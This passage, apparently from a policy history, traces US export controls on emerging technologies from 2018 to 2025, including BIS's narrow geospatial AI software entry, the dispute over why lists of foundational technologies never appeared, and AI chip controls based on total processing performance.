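2. **Even out the positive samples.** The program adjusts their scale, color and rotation, so that every truck appears at a similar size and points the same way. Many developers do the opposite and train a network on copies turned to many angles, so that it learns to ignore direction.
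3. **Train the network on the samples.** Software that only runs a finished network does not qualify.
4. **Find the object in new images.** It must do this with the trained network, by matching the rotational pattern of the samples with that of objects in the imagery. A program that stops after training would fall outside the entry.

A program that lacked any one of these features needed no license under the entry. The description is so specific that it could almost refer to a single product, and the rules for the temporary class allow BIS to describe an item by its model number.

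The 2018 notice had included "neural networks and deep learning" as an example technology. To turn a small part of that into a workable entry, officials had to specify the type of network, the kind of image, the user interface, the data preparation and the recognition method. They set no accuracy threshold, so they needed no standard test. An exporter could check every clause by looking at what the program did, which makes the entry easy to apply.

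The entry was less effective at separating dangerous uses from ordinary ones, because the same program could count tanks at a base or cars in a parking lot. The lawyers Braverman and Wong (2020) warned in *U.S. Adopts Strict Controls for Export of Certain Geo-Spatial Imagery Software Technology* that the entry covered some software for autonomous vehicles.

A developer could also pass on much of the capability without sending the program. The entry covered software for training a network, so if a company had used it to train a network that was excellent at finding trucks, 0D521 would not have required a license to export that network. BIS also created no matching entry for the know-how behind the program. Publishing the source code without restrictions would have put it outside the EAR.

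The control was strict for the few programs it covered. Exporters needed a license for every country except Canada, and the only license exception was for US government agencies. BIS made the rule effective on the day of publication and took comments for the next two months. Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes New 0Y521 Control on Certain Machine Learning* (2020) encouraged machine learning experts to tell the agency about foreign availability, which BIS had not discussed in the rule.

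### Two renewals and a lapse

An item can stay in the temporary class for one year. BIS can extend that twice, a year at a time, if the government has proposed the control to a multilateral regime. After three years the item becomes EAR99 unless BIS has moved it to a permanent entry or the Under Secretary determines that a further extension serves national security or foreign policy.

The class had worked as intended shortly before the 2018 Act. BIS had put temporary controls on parts for producing tritium, a gas used in nuclear weapons, while it sought agreement in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and it moved the parts to a permanent entry in April 2018. Pelter cited this as evidence that the search for emerging technologies was not new.

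The geospatial proposal went to the Wassenaar Arrangement within the first year, but the members did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic. BIS renewed the control in the Federal Register's *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2021). The members' talks in 2021 were too limited for a proper discussion, so BIS renewed it again in *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). There it called the software an emerging technology and linked the control to Section 1758, which it had not done in the original rule.

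The second renewal ran to January 6, 2023. As of June 2026, the table of temporary entries in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still listed the software with that expiry date, and BIS had not amended the table since January 2022. The software therefore appears to have become EAR99 automatically. The table also still listed an epoxy that hides components from X-ray inspection, with a 2016 expiry date.

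The Under Secretary could have extended the control again, but that would have protected little. Developers everywhere could train image-recognition networks with free tools and avoid the control by leaving out one feature. Three months before the control lapsed, the government had begun controlling AI through the chips used to train it.

### Items the regimes supplied

The items in the June 2020 rule came from the Australia Group, a forum of 42 countries and the European Union that keeps common lists of materials and equipment useful for chemical and biological weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of the February 2020 Australia Group Intersessional Decisions* (2020) added precursor chemicals, which can be used to make chemical weapons, and rigid-walled, single-use chambers for growing microbes or cells. Rafaelof noted that none of these items seemed directly related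 to the fourteen categories of 2018.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain New Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2020) followed in October, with items that Wassenaar's members had agreed in December 2019. The law firm Wiley's *Commerce Publishes New Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2020) counts six:

- machine tools that combine cutting with 3D printing;
- software for designing the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced way of printing chips;
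- know-how for finishing the silicon wafers used in 5-nanometre chips;
- tools that get around a device's access controls and extract its data;
- software with which police or intelligence agencies analyze communications obtained from telephone companies;
- craft that fly to the edge of space without going into orbit.

BIS proposed one biotechnology control itself. Automated machines can assemble DNA from a digital sequence, so someone could build part of a dangerous virus without obtaining a sample. The list already covered the more capable machines. In November 2020 BIS proposed adding the software that lets these machines design and build working genetic elements. The Australia Group adopted the control before BIS issued its final rule in October 2021. The government started with a specific proposal and won agreement in under a year, compared with the two to three years Hanke had estimated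 for Wassenaar.

In August 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published controls on four items that Wassenaar had agreed in December 2021. It adopted the other changes agreed then in February 2023. Two of the four were gallium oxide and diamond substrates, base materials for chips that can work at higher voltages and temperatures than existing ones. Another was know-how for pressure gain combustion, which burns fuel in a way that raises the pressure inside an engine instead of lowering it, and could make gas turbines more than 10 percent more efficient. BIS knew of no engine in production that used it, and few other items on the list were as new.

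The fourth was software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. This structure is key to shrinking chips to 3 nanometres and below. The entry covers software specially designed to turn a description of a circuit's logic into the layout a factory uses, or to optimize power or timing.

BIS had trouble applying the term "specially designed" to design software. Design programs differ in their features for particular types of transistor, not in the type of chip they are for, and the details that would show whether a program is "specially designed" may be trade secrets. To work out how exporters could recognize the covered software, BIS delayed the entry by 60 days and asked industry which features particularly suit gate-all-around circuits. Wassenaar's members had agreed the text eight months earlier.

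### Notices that produced no entry

BIS also tried asking about one category at a time. On October 26, 2021, it requested comments on brain-computer interfaces, which let a person control a machine through signals from the brain. It asked whether they could give the United States or an adversary a military or intelligence advantage, and how controls might affect medical research. BIS held a conference on them in February 2023 but had not listed the technology by the end of 2024. Medical uses, such as helping paralyzed people communicate, were much further along than any military use, so controls would have mainly affected patients' devices.

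The Bureau of Industry and Security got further with automated peptide synthesizers, which build short chains of amino acids. Some toxins are such chains. The agency acknowledged the machines' many legitimate uses when it asked for comments in September 2022. It proposed a control in April 2023, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Issues Proposed Rule for Section 1758 Technology Export Controls* (2023).

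The notice on foundational technologies was the vaguest. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Identification and Review of Controls for Certain Foundational Technologies* (2020) came out on August 27, two years after the Act. BIS described foundational technologies essential to national security as those that may warrant stricter controls if one of their uses poses a security threat. This nearly amounts to defining a technology as foundational if it should be controlled. BIS named no specific technology but mentioned areas to examine, including chipmaking equipment, lasers, sensors and underwater systems. Exporting these to military buyers in China, Russia and Venezuela already required a license.

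BIS asked eight questions, including whether controls based on uses or buyers might work better and whether to include testing and certification equipment. It also settled a disagreement over Section 1758 of the Act by stating that "technologies" here included goods and software as well as know-how. Wolf and the chipmakers' association had argued that the section covers only know-how. The plan depended on BIS's reading because most of the areas it mentioned consist of equipment.

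Rafaelof counted 54 comments, compared with 246 on the emerging technologies notice. Pelter later said that BIS had reviewed about 80, and the difference is unexplained. Pelter told the commission that foreign availability was probably an even greater problem for these technologies, as the regimes had stopped controlling some of the candidates because buyers could get them elsewhere. BIS was preparing proposals for the regimes. Pelter argued that, in the meantime, the 2020 expansion of the military end-use rule served Congress's purpose.

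That argument has some force, because a rule based on the buyer can restrict an ordinary laser without requiring a license for every laser sold to China. But it applies only if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer is military. Commerce's regulatory agenda still listed August 2022 as the date for a proposed rule to identify emerging and foundational technologies, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Control, Section 232 Tariff Exclusion Rules on DOC Docket* (2022). BIS never issued such a general rule.

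### "Section 1758 technologies"

By May 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security had stopped trying to distinguish emerging technologies from foundational ones. In *Commerce Control List* (2022), a proposal on marine toxins published on May 23, it announced that it would call everything it identified under the Export Control Reform Act a "Section 1758 technology".

BIS gave several reasons for dropping the distinction between "emerging" and "foundational" technologies. Sorting technologies into the two classes had sometimes delayed controls, and the Act neither defines the terms nor treats them differently. A technology can also be both at once, if one company already uses an improved version in production while its competitors are still developing theirs. Some commenters had suggested parameters for "foundational", but BIS did not think they meaningfully separated it from "emerging".

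The toxins showed how hard it was to separate emerging technologies from foundational ones. Algae, bacteria and corals produce brevetoxins, gonyautoxins, nodularins and palytoxin naturally, and some of these toxins can kill people. The toxins themselves are hardly emerging, but new methods had made them easier to produce and purify. BIS could have called the toxins foundational and their synthesis emerging without changing the resulting control.

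This is a sound reading of the Act, and the change had no effect on CFIUS, but it removed one way of checking what the government had done. Until May 2022, BIS had called every technology it listed under the Act "emerging". After that, nobody could tell from the label whether BIS had identified a foundational technology.

The toxin control went through quickly. BIS proposed it as a unilateral measure, but about six weeks later, in early July, the Australia Group adopted controls on the same four toxins at a meeting in Paris. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023) made the control final on January 17. BIS had received only two comments, one asking whether genes that code for the toxins would also need a license and the other about patents on COVID vaccines. The same rule removed cholera toxin from the list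 because medical researchers now used it widely and it had never been the focus of a weapons program.

### Matching controls outside Wassenaar

Russia has a veto at Wassenaar, and after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies could hardly expect it to approve new controls on the most advanced technology. Members still agreed on some changes that December, which the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted in *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). They did not agree on controls for quantum computers or on several proposals for advanced chipmaking.

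Pelter had already told the commission in 2021 that BIS worked with smaller groups of like-minded countries when the regimes could not achieve its objectives. Governments now began to write the same controls into their own laws. Spain did so in May 2023, France and Britain early in 2024, and Canada that summer. Their thresholds for quantum computers were identical, which suggests that officials had agreed on the text beforehand.

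The United States followed on September 6, 2024, with 18 new entries. They covered quantum computers, the cooling equipment and purified silicon and germanium used to build them, machines that print metal parts, and know-how for gate-all-around chips.

The threshold for quantum computers is based on the number of qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) and the error rate of operations on pairs of qubits. A computer with 34 to 99 qubits is controlled only if its error rate is one in 10,000 or lower. The error-rate cutoff rises with the number of qubits, and computers with 2,000 or more are controlled whatever their error rate. A threshold based on qubit count alone would have covered large machines too unreliable to be useful. The builder can measure both numbers, much as a toolmaker measures repeatability.

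BIS required a license for nearly every destination, then created a license exception for countries that had adopted equivalent controls. This gave other governments a reason to adopt such controls, since their companies could then buy from American suppliers without waiting for a license. BIS could add a country to the exception as soon as it adopted the controls, and no single country could block the others.

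In response to a complaint from 2018, the agency also chose not to require licenses to share the quantum know-how with foreign staff working in the United States. Instead, it told employers to report when they shared it with staff from countries such as China. This spared laboratories the delay that physicists had feared, but the reports reach officials only after the employee has learned the technology.

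Each country needs its own legal basis for a control adopted outside the Arrangement, and some have little power to restrict items that no regime has listed. Until a supplier country acts, its companies can sell what their American competitors need a license to export. China, which builds its own quantum computers, is outside both groups.

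## 2021 to 2024: The dispute over why the list never came

By June 2021, almost three years after Congress ordered the government to identify emerging and foundational technologies, the Commerce Department had published neither of the two lists that many people expected. That month Rafaelof, the analyst at the congressional US-China commission, wrote that the department had "failed to carry out its responsibilities". Rafaelof also asked whether Congress should have the department's inspector general investigate, and whether Commerce was the right department for the job. The commission did not formally endorse its staff's conclusions, but Commissioner Michael Wessel defended the staff's work at a hearing that September.

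Jeremy Pelter, then acting head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), replied that critics had misunderstood the process. Pelter said BIS would not publish a separate list because it added each technology to the existing Commerce Control List once officials had identified it, and this work would never be finished. The Act supports this reading, since it requires an ongoing process rather than a single list. Hanke, who helped draft the investment bill, testified that its drafters had expected lists but did not write that expectation into the law.

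At the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on U.S.-China Relations in 2021* (2021), Commissioner Derek Scissors asked how Congress should judge BIS's progress if it could not go by the fourteen categories of 2018 or the 37 items listed so far. Pelter said that no specific number would do, and that BIS acted when it could identify a technology and support its account of the risk with facts. Scissors then turned to foundational technologies. Because these already exist, officials could not blame the delay on the difficulty of foreseeing them, yet BIS had taken two years to publish its first request for comments, and nothing had followed in the year since. Pelter would not say whether action was one year away or two.

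The weak point in the BIS defense was that the process had no deadline and no measure of success, so nobody could show that it had failed. In 2023 the Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee counted "zero foundational technology controls". The count is a little unfair, since BIS had stopped sorting technologies into emerging and foundational in 2022, and the marine toxins it listed could have counted as either. But the drafters had in mind the know-how behind older generations of semiconductors, and BIS had identified none of that under the Act by then.

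### The rival explanations

The committee's majority blamed the bureau's culture. BIS belongs to a department that exists to increase exports, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser under President Trump, said that it "has struggled to reconcile" that aim with its security mission. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of BIS, thought the bureau saw itself more as an export promoter than a security regulator. Numerous current and former officers, whom the committee does not name, told its staff much the same.

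Wessel suspected that the delay was a policy choice. The Trump administration had often acted alone, and Wessel feared that BIS had since replaced that energetic approach with an effort to reach agreement with allies, which was "exceptionally slow". Pelter denied that BIS had a policy of moving slowly but defended its preference for working with allies. Pelter cited the strict American satellite controls of 1999, after which the American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 percent (1996 to 1998) to 41 percent (2002 to 2005).

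Kevin Wolf, the former head of export administration, argued in 2021 that willing allies often lacked the legal power to help. The multilateral regimes exist to stop the spread of weapons, he explained, so they list items for their connection to weapons, regardless of which country is buying. Most allied export laws cover only the items on those lists and, with rare exceptions, give governments no authority to protect a technological lead, secure a supply chain or stop a buyer from using ordinary commercial products for mass surveillance.

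Wolf also thought nobody had defined the task. To control missiles, experts start from a missile and work out which parts, software and know-how someone needs to build it. The 2018 Act told officials to find technologies essential to national security but gave them nothing comparable to start from. Agencies do use the term differently. Cinelli, an export control lawyer who also testified in 2021, gives the example of tantalum, a metal the Interior Department lists as a critical mineral. Export officials put a plate of 99.95 percent pure tantalum in the residual class EAR99.

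Other witnesses cited the government's limited capacity. Wolf told the commissioners that the government had world-class experts on stealth aircraft and electronic warfare, but that nobody had designed the system for AI, quantum computing or purely commercial chips. He said hiring took about a year and the agencies were "frankly, overwhelmed". Commissioner Carolyn Bartholomew thought the need for several departments to agree slowed everything down, and Cinelli suspected that Commerce was struggling to balance security against industry's interest in innovation. Pelter added that BIS was already using the Entity List and the rule on military buyers to do what Congress wanted from controls on foundational technologies.

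These explanations overlap, but each leads to a different expectation.

| Explanation | What one would expect if it were the main cause |
|---|---|
| BIS puts trade first | Few costly unilateral controls on any technology |
| BIS waits for allies | Mostly items that a regime has already agreed |
| Regimes and allied laws do not fit the task | Weapons-related items pass and commercial ones stall, especially where Russia has a vote |
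| Nobody defined the task | Little progress until someone states a goal that officials can turn into technical limits |
| Too few experts | Slow work everywhere, and the slowest in unfamiliar fields |
| Departments disagree | Drafts that BIS wants stall in other departments |
| Other tools sufficed | Many controls on buyers and uses, few on items |

### Weapons-related items moved fastest

The Australia Group quickly adopted controls on marine toxins and on software for DNA synthesis machines, both obviously connected to biological weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement never agreed to control the software for analyzing geospatial imagery. In later testimony, Wolf noted that the Australia Group is the only one of the four regimes without Russia or China as a member.

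These cases fit the argument that the regimes suit some technologies and not others. Russia's veto was not the main obstacle in the first years after the Act. Wolf dates the blockage from 2021, and Wassenaar's members agreed on five emerging technologies in December 2018 and six more a year later.

BIS waited for allies on nearly everything it listed up to January 2023, since a regime had accepted 45 of the 46 items. Pelter presented that share as a strength. But as Wolf pointed out, the 2018 Act states that identifying these technologies should be "in addition to traditional efforts" to update the regimes' lists. Much of what BIS counted as progress was that traditional work, published under a new name. The toxins and the DNA software were exceptions, because BIS itself had proposed controls on them.

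The slowness of the regimes also does not explain why BIS rarely imposed controls first and negotiated later. BIS could use its temporary class for unlisted items, which Wolf had devised, without any ally's agreement. After the Act, it did so for only one emerging technology, the geospatial software. Cinelli urged officials to use temporary controls more while they decided what to do, though she conceded that they must first know which technology they are looking for.

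Wolf's recollections count against the idea that feuding departments caused the delay. He told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that during his seven years at BIS, the Defense Department never asked for a temporary control that the bureau refused. But he was describing his own record, and he left in 2017, before the Act.

### License votes and unused advisers

To support its charge that BIS favors trade, the House committee's majority cited figures on the Operating Committee, whose chair, a BIS official, rules on disputed license applications. In fiscal year 2017, departments escalated 336 applications. The chair decided 112 of them without consensus, approving 66 and denying 46. In 18 of those cases, about one in six, the chair ruled against the majority of departments. Other departments appealed 17 decisions to the next level. By fiscal year 2019, decisions without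 consensus had risen by 60 percent.

These figures show that the departments often disagreed and that BIS sometimes overruled the rest. The approval of 59 percent of disputed applications suggests some lean toward exporters, but not that BIS always sided with them. The figures cover sales that already needed a license, so they are not direct evidence of whether officials were reluctant to add new technologies to the control list.

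The committee's examples of late action are more relevant. BIS put Phytium, a Chinese supercomputing firm involved in weapons programs, on the Entity List only after the *Washington Post* had written about it. The majority took this as evidence that the bureau reacts to crises instead of preventing them. A pro-trade culture could explain that, but so could the lack of a stated goal, since officials without one tend to act when an embarrassing case forces them to.

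BIS's limited use of its advisory committee on emerging technology is harder to excuse. BIS began recruiting members for the committee's new role in August 2018, but the committee, with 19 representatives from industry and universities, did not meet in that role until May 2020. By June 2021 it had met only twice more and published no conclusions, and the responsible assistant secretary had not asked it for any special reports, according to Rafaelof. BIS did set up working groups with the National Security Council for some technologies, and these groups included agencies that fund research. But the Act had told officials to seek outside expertise because they would not always have enough of their own, so a shortage of government experts was a reason to use the committee more.

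Even so, BIS was short of staff. It requested five more positions for this work in its 2021 budget, a small number for a search across fourteen fields. In 2024 Wolf reported that the export control staff was not much larger than when he left, though its tasks had grown dramatically. BIS lacked the resources to evaluate how well most of its controls worked.

### What changed with chips

In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced the kind of objective that Wolf had asked for. He said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational ones such as advanced logic and memory chips. The next month BIS imposed sweeping controls, defined by measurable limits, on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

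Officials must have drafted most of the rule before the speech, so the month between them doesn't measure how fast BIS worked. But the rule still contrasts sharply with the previous four years, when BIS turned the 2018 microprocessor category into a few narrow entries, all of which Wassenaar had agreed to first. With roughly the same staff, BIS now wrote what Wolf considers some of the most complex export control rules ever published, before any ally had matched them.

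A pro-trade culture and a lack of staff therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The House committee's majority offers a partial answer by crediting the White House with taking more control over BIS. On that view, the culture held the bureau back until the White House overruled it. The majority also noted that the chip controls came only after the government learned that China had used American technology in developing hypersonic weapons. The public evidence does not rule out either account.

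White House pressure alone was not enough to produce controls. In the same speech, Sullivan also called biotechnology and clean energy technology "force multipliers". In May 2024 Wolf described the chip controls as stable policy and expected controls on quantum computers soon, but called biotechnology controls "more uncertain". Processors can be compared by speed, and quantum computers by their number of qubits and their errors, but biotechnology as a whole has no comparable measure.

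Another advantage of chips was that a few friendly countries supplied the equipment for making them. Pelter had said in 2021 that acting alone could be very effective where the United States had strategic control of a "choke-point technology", so the chip rule is consistent with the BIS defense. Japan and the Netherlands imposed export controls on some of the same equipment in the summer of 2023. Because the chip case combined a stated goal, a measurable product and concentrated supply, nobody can tell from it how much each contributed.

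The lack of a defined task still explains more of the pattern than any other single cause. BIS moved quickly where officials knew what they were trying to prevent and could describe the item, as with the toxins and the chips. It made no progress on brain-computer interfaces, where it was still asking what the military use might be. The administrations still share the blame, because defining national security for this purpose was their job. In 2021 Wolf thought that the Trump administration had not done it and that the Biden administration probably hadn't yet. He acknowledged a dilemma, since companies may move the work abroad if officials announce years ahead what they plan to control.

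The claim that other tools made a list unnecessary is partly right. By September 2021 about 420 Chinese entities were on the Entity List and another 73 were on a list of military buyers, so BIS was clearly putting much of its effort into controlling who received exports. That met some of the concern about exports. But by 2024 no other country had restricted its own companies' sales to the firms on the Entity List, so foreign suppliers could replace American ones unless US law also covered their products. Neither list gives CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments, any power over a minority stake in an American start-up.

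### What the delay cost

Congress had wanted the listings largely so that CFIUS could review minority stakes in start-ups with sensitive technology. Rafaelof argued that, until the listings came, CFIUS had no guide to the riskiest deals, and cited Georgetown University research finding that American AI start-ups had received just over $17 billion in foreign investment in 2019 and 2020. Undisclosed deals might have been worth twice as much.

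The $17 billion total covers investors from all countries, including close allies, and does not separate out Chinese money. It also does not show how many investors got a board seat or access to technical secrets. Without one of these, CFIUS could not have reviewed a minority stake even in a listed technology. The total measures investment in a field that the missing controls might have covered, but not any resulting harm.

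It also leaves open what a listing would have changed. An entry as narrow as the one for geospatial software would have brought few AI companies under review. A broad entry would have brought in many more, but it would also have required licenses for their ordinary exports to China, because the two systems use the same entries.

In May 2020 CFIUS stopped Ekso Bionics, a California maker of robotic exoskeletons, from forming a joint venture with Chinese investors, although no entry for emerging robotics existed at the time. Rafaelof cited the case as an example of the uncertainty companies faced, but it also shows that CFIUS could sometimes act without a new listing.

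Hanke made the stronger legal point. In three years, by Hanke's informed guess, CFIUS had probably not reviewed a single minority investment involving a technology controlled under the new section, and the real gap was in technologies that nobody had listed. Robin Cleveland, the commission's vice chairman, suggested that CFIUS use the emerging technologies already listed, about 38 by Cleveland's estimate, as a guide for deciding which deals to ask about. Wolf recalled that in about a thousand cases the Treasury Department, which chairs CFIUS, had never refused a Defense Department request to question the parties. But asking about a deal does not give CFIUS the power to block it, and Cinelli noted that the committee can act only on transactions within its jurisdiction.

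The delay between allied agreement and American listing is easier to measure. Cinelli pointed out that Wassenaar's members agreed on six technologies in December 2019 and that BIS published them in October 2020. For almost ten months they did not count as critical, so a foreign investor could buy into a company making one of them without a mandatory filing, and perhaps without any review. Listing took about five months for the batch agreed in 2018 and about eight for the one agreed in 2021. Officials could have avoided most of this delay without identifying any new technologies.

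Rafaelof also reported that uncertainty was making foreign investors more wary of companies whose technology might later be controlled. Foreign direct investment in the United States fell by 37.7 percent in 2019, but Rafaelof cautioned that investment was falling worldwide and that many other policies were unsettled at the time.

Hanke and Cinelli both wanted to loosen the link between export controls and investment review, so that CFIUS or its member departments could decide which technologies warranted an investment review. Cinelli argued that selling a product and selling its maker carry different risks. The United States might safely export a controlled device to a country, but a company from that country that bought the manufacturer would also gain control over the design, the supply chain and future development. The same 2018 defense act had authorized the Defense Department to keep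 a list of critical technologies and to use it in advising on foreign investments, but listing a technology there does not bring a deal within CFIUS's jurisdiction.

Wolf preferred to keep the link. He told the commissioners that broad categories might lead harmless investors to avoid the United States, and that American companies would then lose money they need for research to foreign competitors. His concern applies most to rules that require every investor in a broad field to file. Hanke's proposal would have kept the existing limits, so a passive investor with no board seat, no access to technical secrets and no say over the technology would still not have had to file.

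## 2022 to 2026: Controlling AI chips by measured performance

In an August 2022 letter, the US government told Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, that it needed a license to sell two of its chips, the A100 and the H100, to China. Nvidia disclosed the letter in a securities filing. Six weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule that set performance limits instead of naming the two chips, so that every chip company could check its own products.

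BIS could write such limits because an AI chip has a measurable speed. Training and running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying numbers and adding the results. A chip's designer knows how many of these operations the chip can do per second before it is manufactured, and advertises the figure on the data sheet. Neural network software has no comparable figure, so when BIS controlled one such program in 2020, it had to describe the program's on-screen tools and training steps.

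Few companies could supply the chips. The American companies Nvidia and AMD designed most of the advanced AI chips on the world market, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made nearly all of them. The rule also covered chips made abroad with American technology or tools, so Chinese buyers could not avoid it by ordering directly from TSMC. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later described its targets as "key gateway items" that Chinese organizations needed and that China did not make.

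### Speed and connections

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added an entry for AI chips, 3A090, to the Commerce Control List, and another for computers that contain them. To be covered, a chip needed a speed of at least 4,800, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. It also needed a total transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second across all its connections except those to memory, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Exporters needed a license for China, which the bureau would normally refuse. The requirement did not apply to deemed exports.

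The limit applied to each chip, whereas the limits of the 1990s had applied to whole computers, and buyers could evade those by linking several computers that each fell below the limit. Under the 2022 rule, every A100 in a cluster needed a license.

BIS included the transfer rate because no single chip can train a large AI model. Developers split the work among hundreds or thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results. If the links are slow, fast chips spend much of their time waiting.

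Nvidia redesigned its chips so that they would not meet the second test. The A800, announced in November 2022, calculated as fast as the A100, but Nvidia cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, which followed in 2023, calculated as fast as the H100, but Nvidia cut its link speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia could sell both chips to China without a license.

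The slower link was a smaller obstacle than BIS had hoped. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The model, released in December 2024, was competitive with leading American models of the time. The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" describes how the company designed the model and the communication between chips to suit the hardware.

### Total processing performance

The first speed test also had a drafting problem. A commenter pointed out that chip companies had no agreed definition of an "operation". BIS accepted the point and worked with its advisory committee on information systems to define total processing performance (TPP). An engineer calculates it as follows:

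1. Take the largest number of multiply-and-add steps that the chip can do in a second, in trillions, without counting any it could skip because one of the numbers is zero.
2. Double it, because each step contains two operations.
3. Multiply by the bit length of the numbers.
4. Repeat for each bit length the chip supports, and keep the highest result.

Nvidia's data sheet lists the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 156 trillion multiply-and-add steps. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but 2 × 312 × 8 is also 4,992, so a seller cannot change its classification by quoting the 8-bit speed instead.

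Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H100, assuming the chip can skip half the operations because they involve zeros. Without this assumption, the figure is 989.5 trillion, and the TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The H20, a later chip for the Chinese market, performs 148 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368.

The table shows the same calculations for Nvidia's main chips in the dispute. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The last two columns are in gigabytes per second.

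| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link to other chips | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

In October 2023 BIS dropped the transfer rate from the thresholds. A chip now fell under the main part of the entry if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density at least 5.92. The first test covered both the A800 and the H800. According to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily, BIS added the density test to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power out of a larger number of smaller chips.

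Suppose a company split the A100's design into three equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but it would also have a third of the area, so its density would still be 6.0 and it would need a license. Four equal chips would fall outside the test, since each would have a TPP of 1,248, but the buyer would have to connect four times as many chips, which costs more and slows the work.

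Both numbers are just below the A100's TPP of 4,992 and density of 6.04. BIS had in effect chosen a 2020 product as the limit and expressed it in general terms. The computer limits of the 1990s rose nearly a thousandfold as ordinary machines improved, but BIS kept the TPP limit at 4,800 while American chips became several times faster. The gap between the chips China could buy freely and the best ones therefore widened every year without a new rule.

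### What chip companies found in the rule

The 2022 rule drew 43 public comments. One commenter said that only a small group of specialists could understand it, and another said that companies would have to check tens of millions of items. BIS disagreed with the first commenter but simplified the calculation. It also named the nine other list entries that could contain equally powerful chips, after companies complained that they could not tell where to look.

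After a commenter asked for a clearer definition of the transfer rate, BIS replied in the 2023 rule that it was keeping the transfer rate test, although the new thresholds did not include it.

The same rule extended the license requirement beyond China to several dozen other countries, to make it harder to route chips through them. It also covered companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. A Chinese company therefore needed a license for chips in its own data center in Malaysia, but not to rent the same chips from a Malaysian company. A commenter had warned about this gap. BIS replied that it shared the concern and was considering what to do, but it took three more years to act.

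Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the 2023 thresholds. Below the main limit, BIS had set a second band for chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Companies had to notify BIS before selling these chips to China, and BIS could then require a license. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, so it narrowly misses both parts of the band.

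Nvidia achieved this with a chip as large as the H100 but with only 15 percent of its speed, which wasted much of the silicon. Because the rule no longer limited the transfer rate, Nvidia could restore the full link of 900 gigabytes per second. It also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100 has. Memory speed matters most when a finished model answers users, because the chip has to read the model's weights again for every word or part of a word it produces. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for running models, a difference TPP did not measure.

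In December 2024, BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit next to an AI processor. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes eight new list entries and changes to eight more, including the memory controls. Chinese chip designers needed this memory for their own processors, and companies in South Korea and the United States made nearly all of it.

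Another weakness appeared in October 2024, when the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made component inside an AI chip from Huawei, which leads China's efforts to replace Nvidia. Huawei was on the Entity List, so TSMC could not lawfully supply it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires factories to presume that a customer's advanced processor is a controlled data center chip unless the customer is approved or the factory has specific evidence to the contrary. This reversed the usual arrangement, in which an item needs no license until someone determines that it does.

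Also in January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with quotas by country, and it included the first control on model weights. The chipmakers' association, SIA (2025), rejected the government's assurance that the rule would not affect most AI technology, saying that it covered mainstream products, including consumer products and older chips already in use around the world, regardless of how buyers used them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

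### The H20 and H200 decisions

On April 9, 2025, officials told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. According to the company's securities filing, the requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or the two combined, because buyers might use such chips in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS did not change the published thresholds. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on chips and orders it could no longer use.

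The requirement held for three months. In July the government assured Nvidia that it would grant licenses, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to trade talks with China over rare earth magnets. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. The H20 itself had not changed, and the government was plainly using export controls as a bargaining tool, as companies and former officials had warned in 2018 and 2019 that it might.

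By then the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying the H20. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

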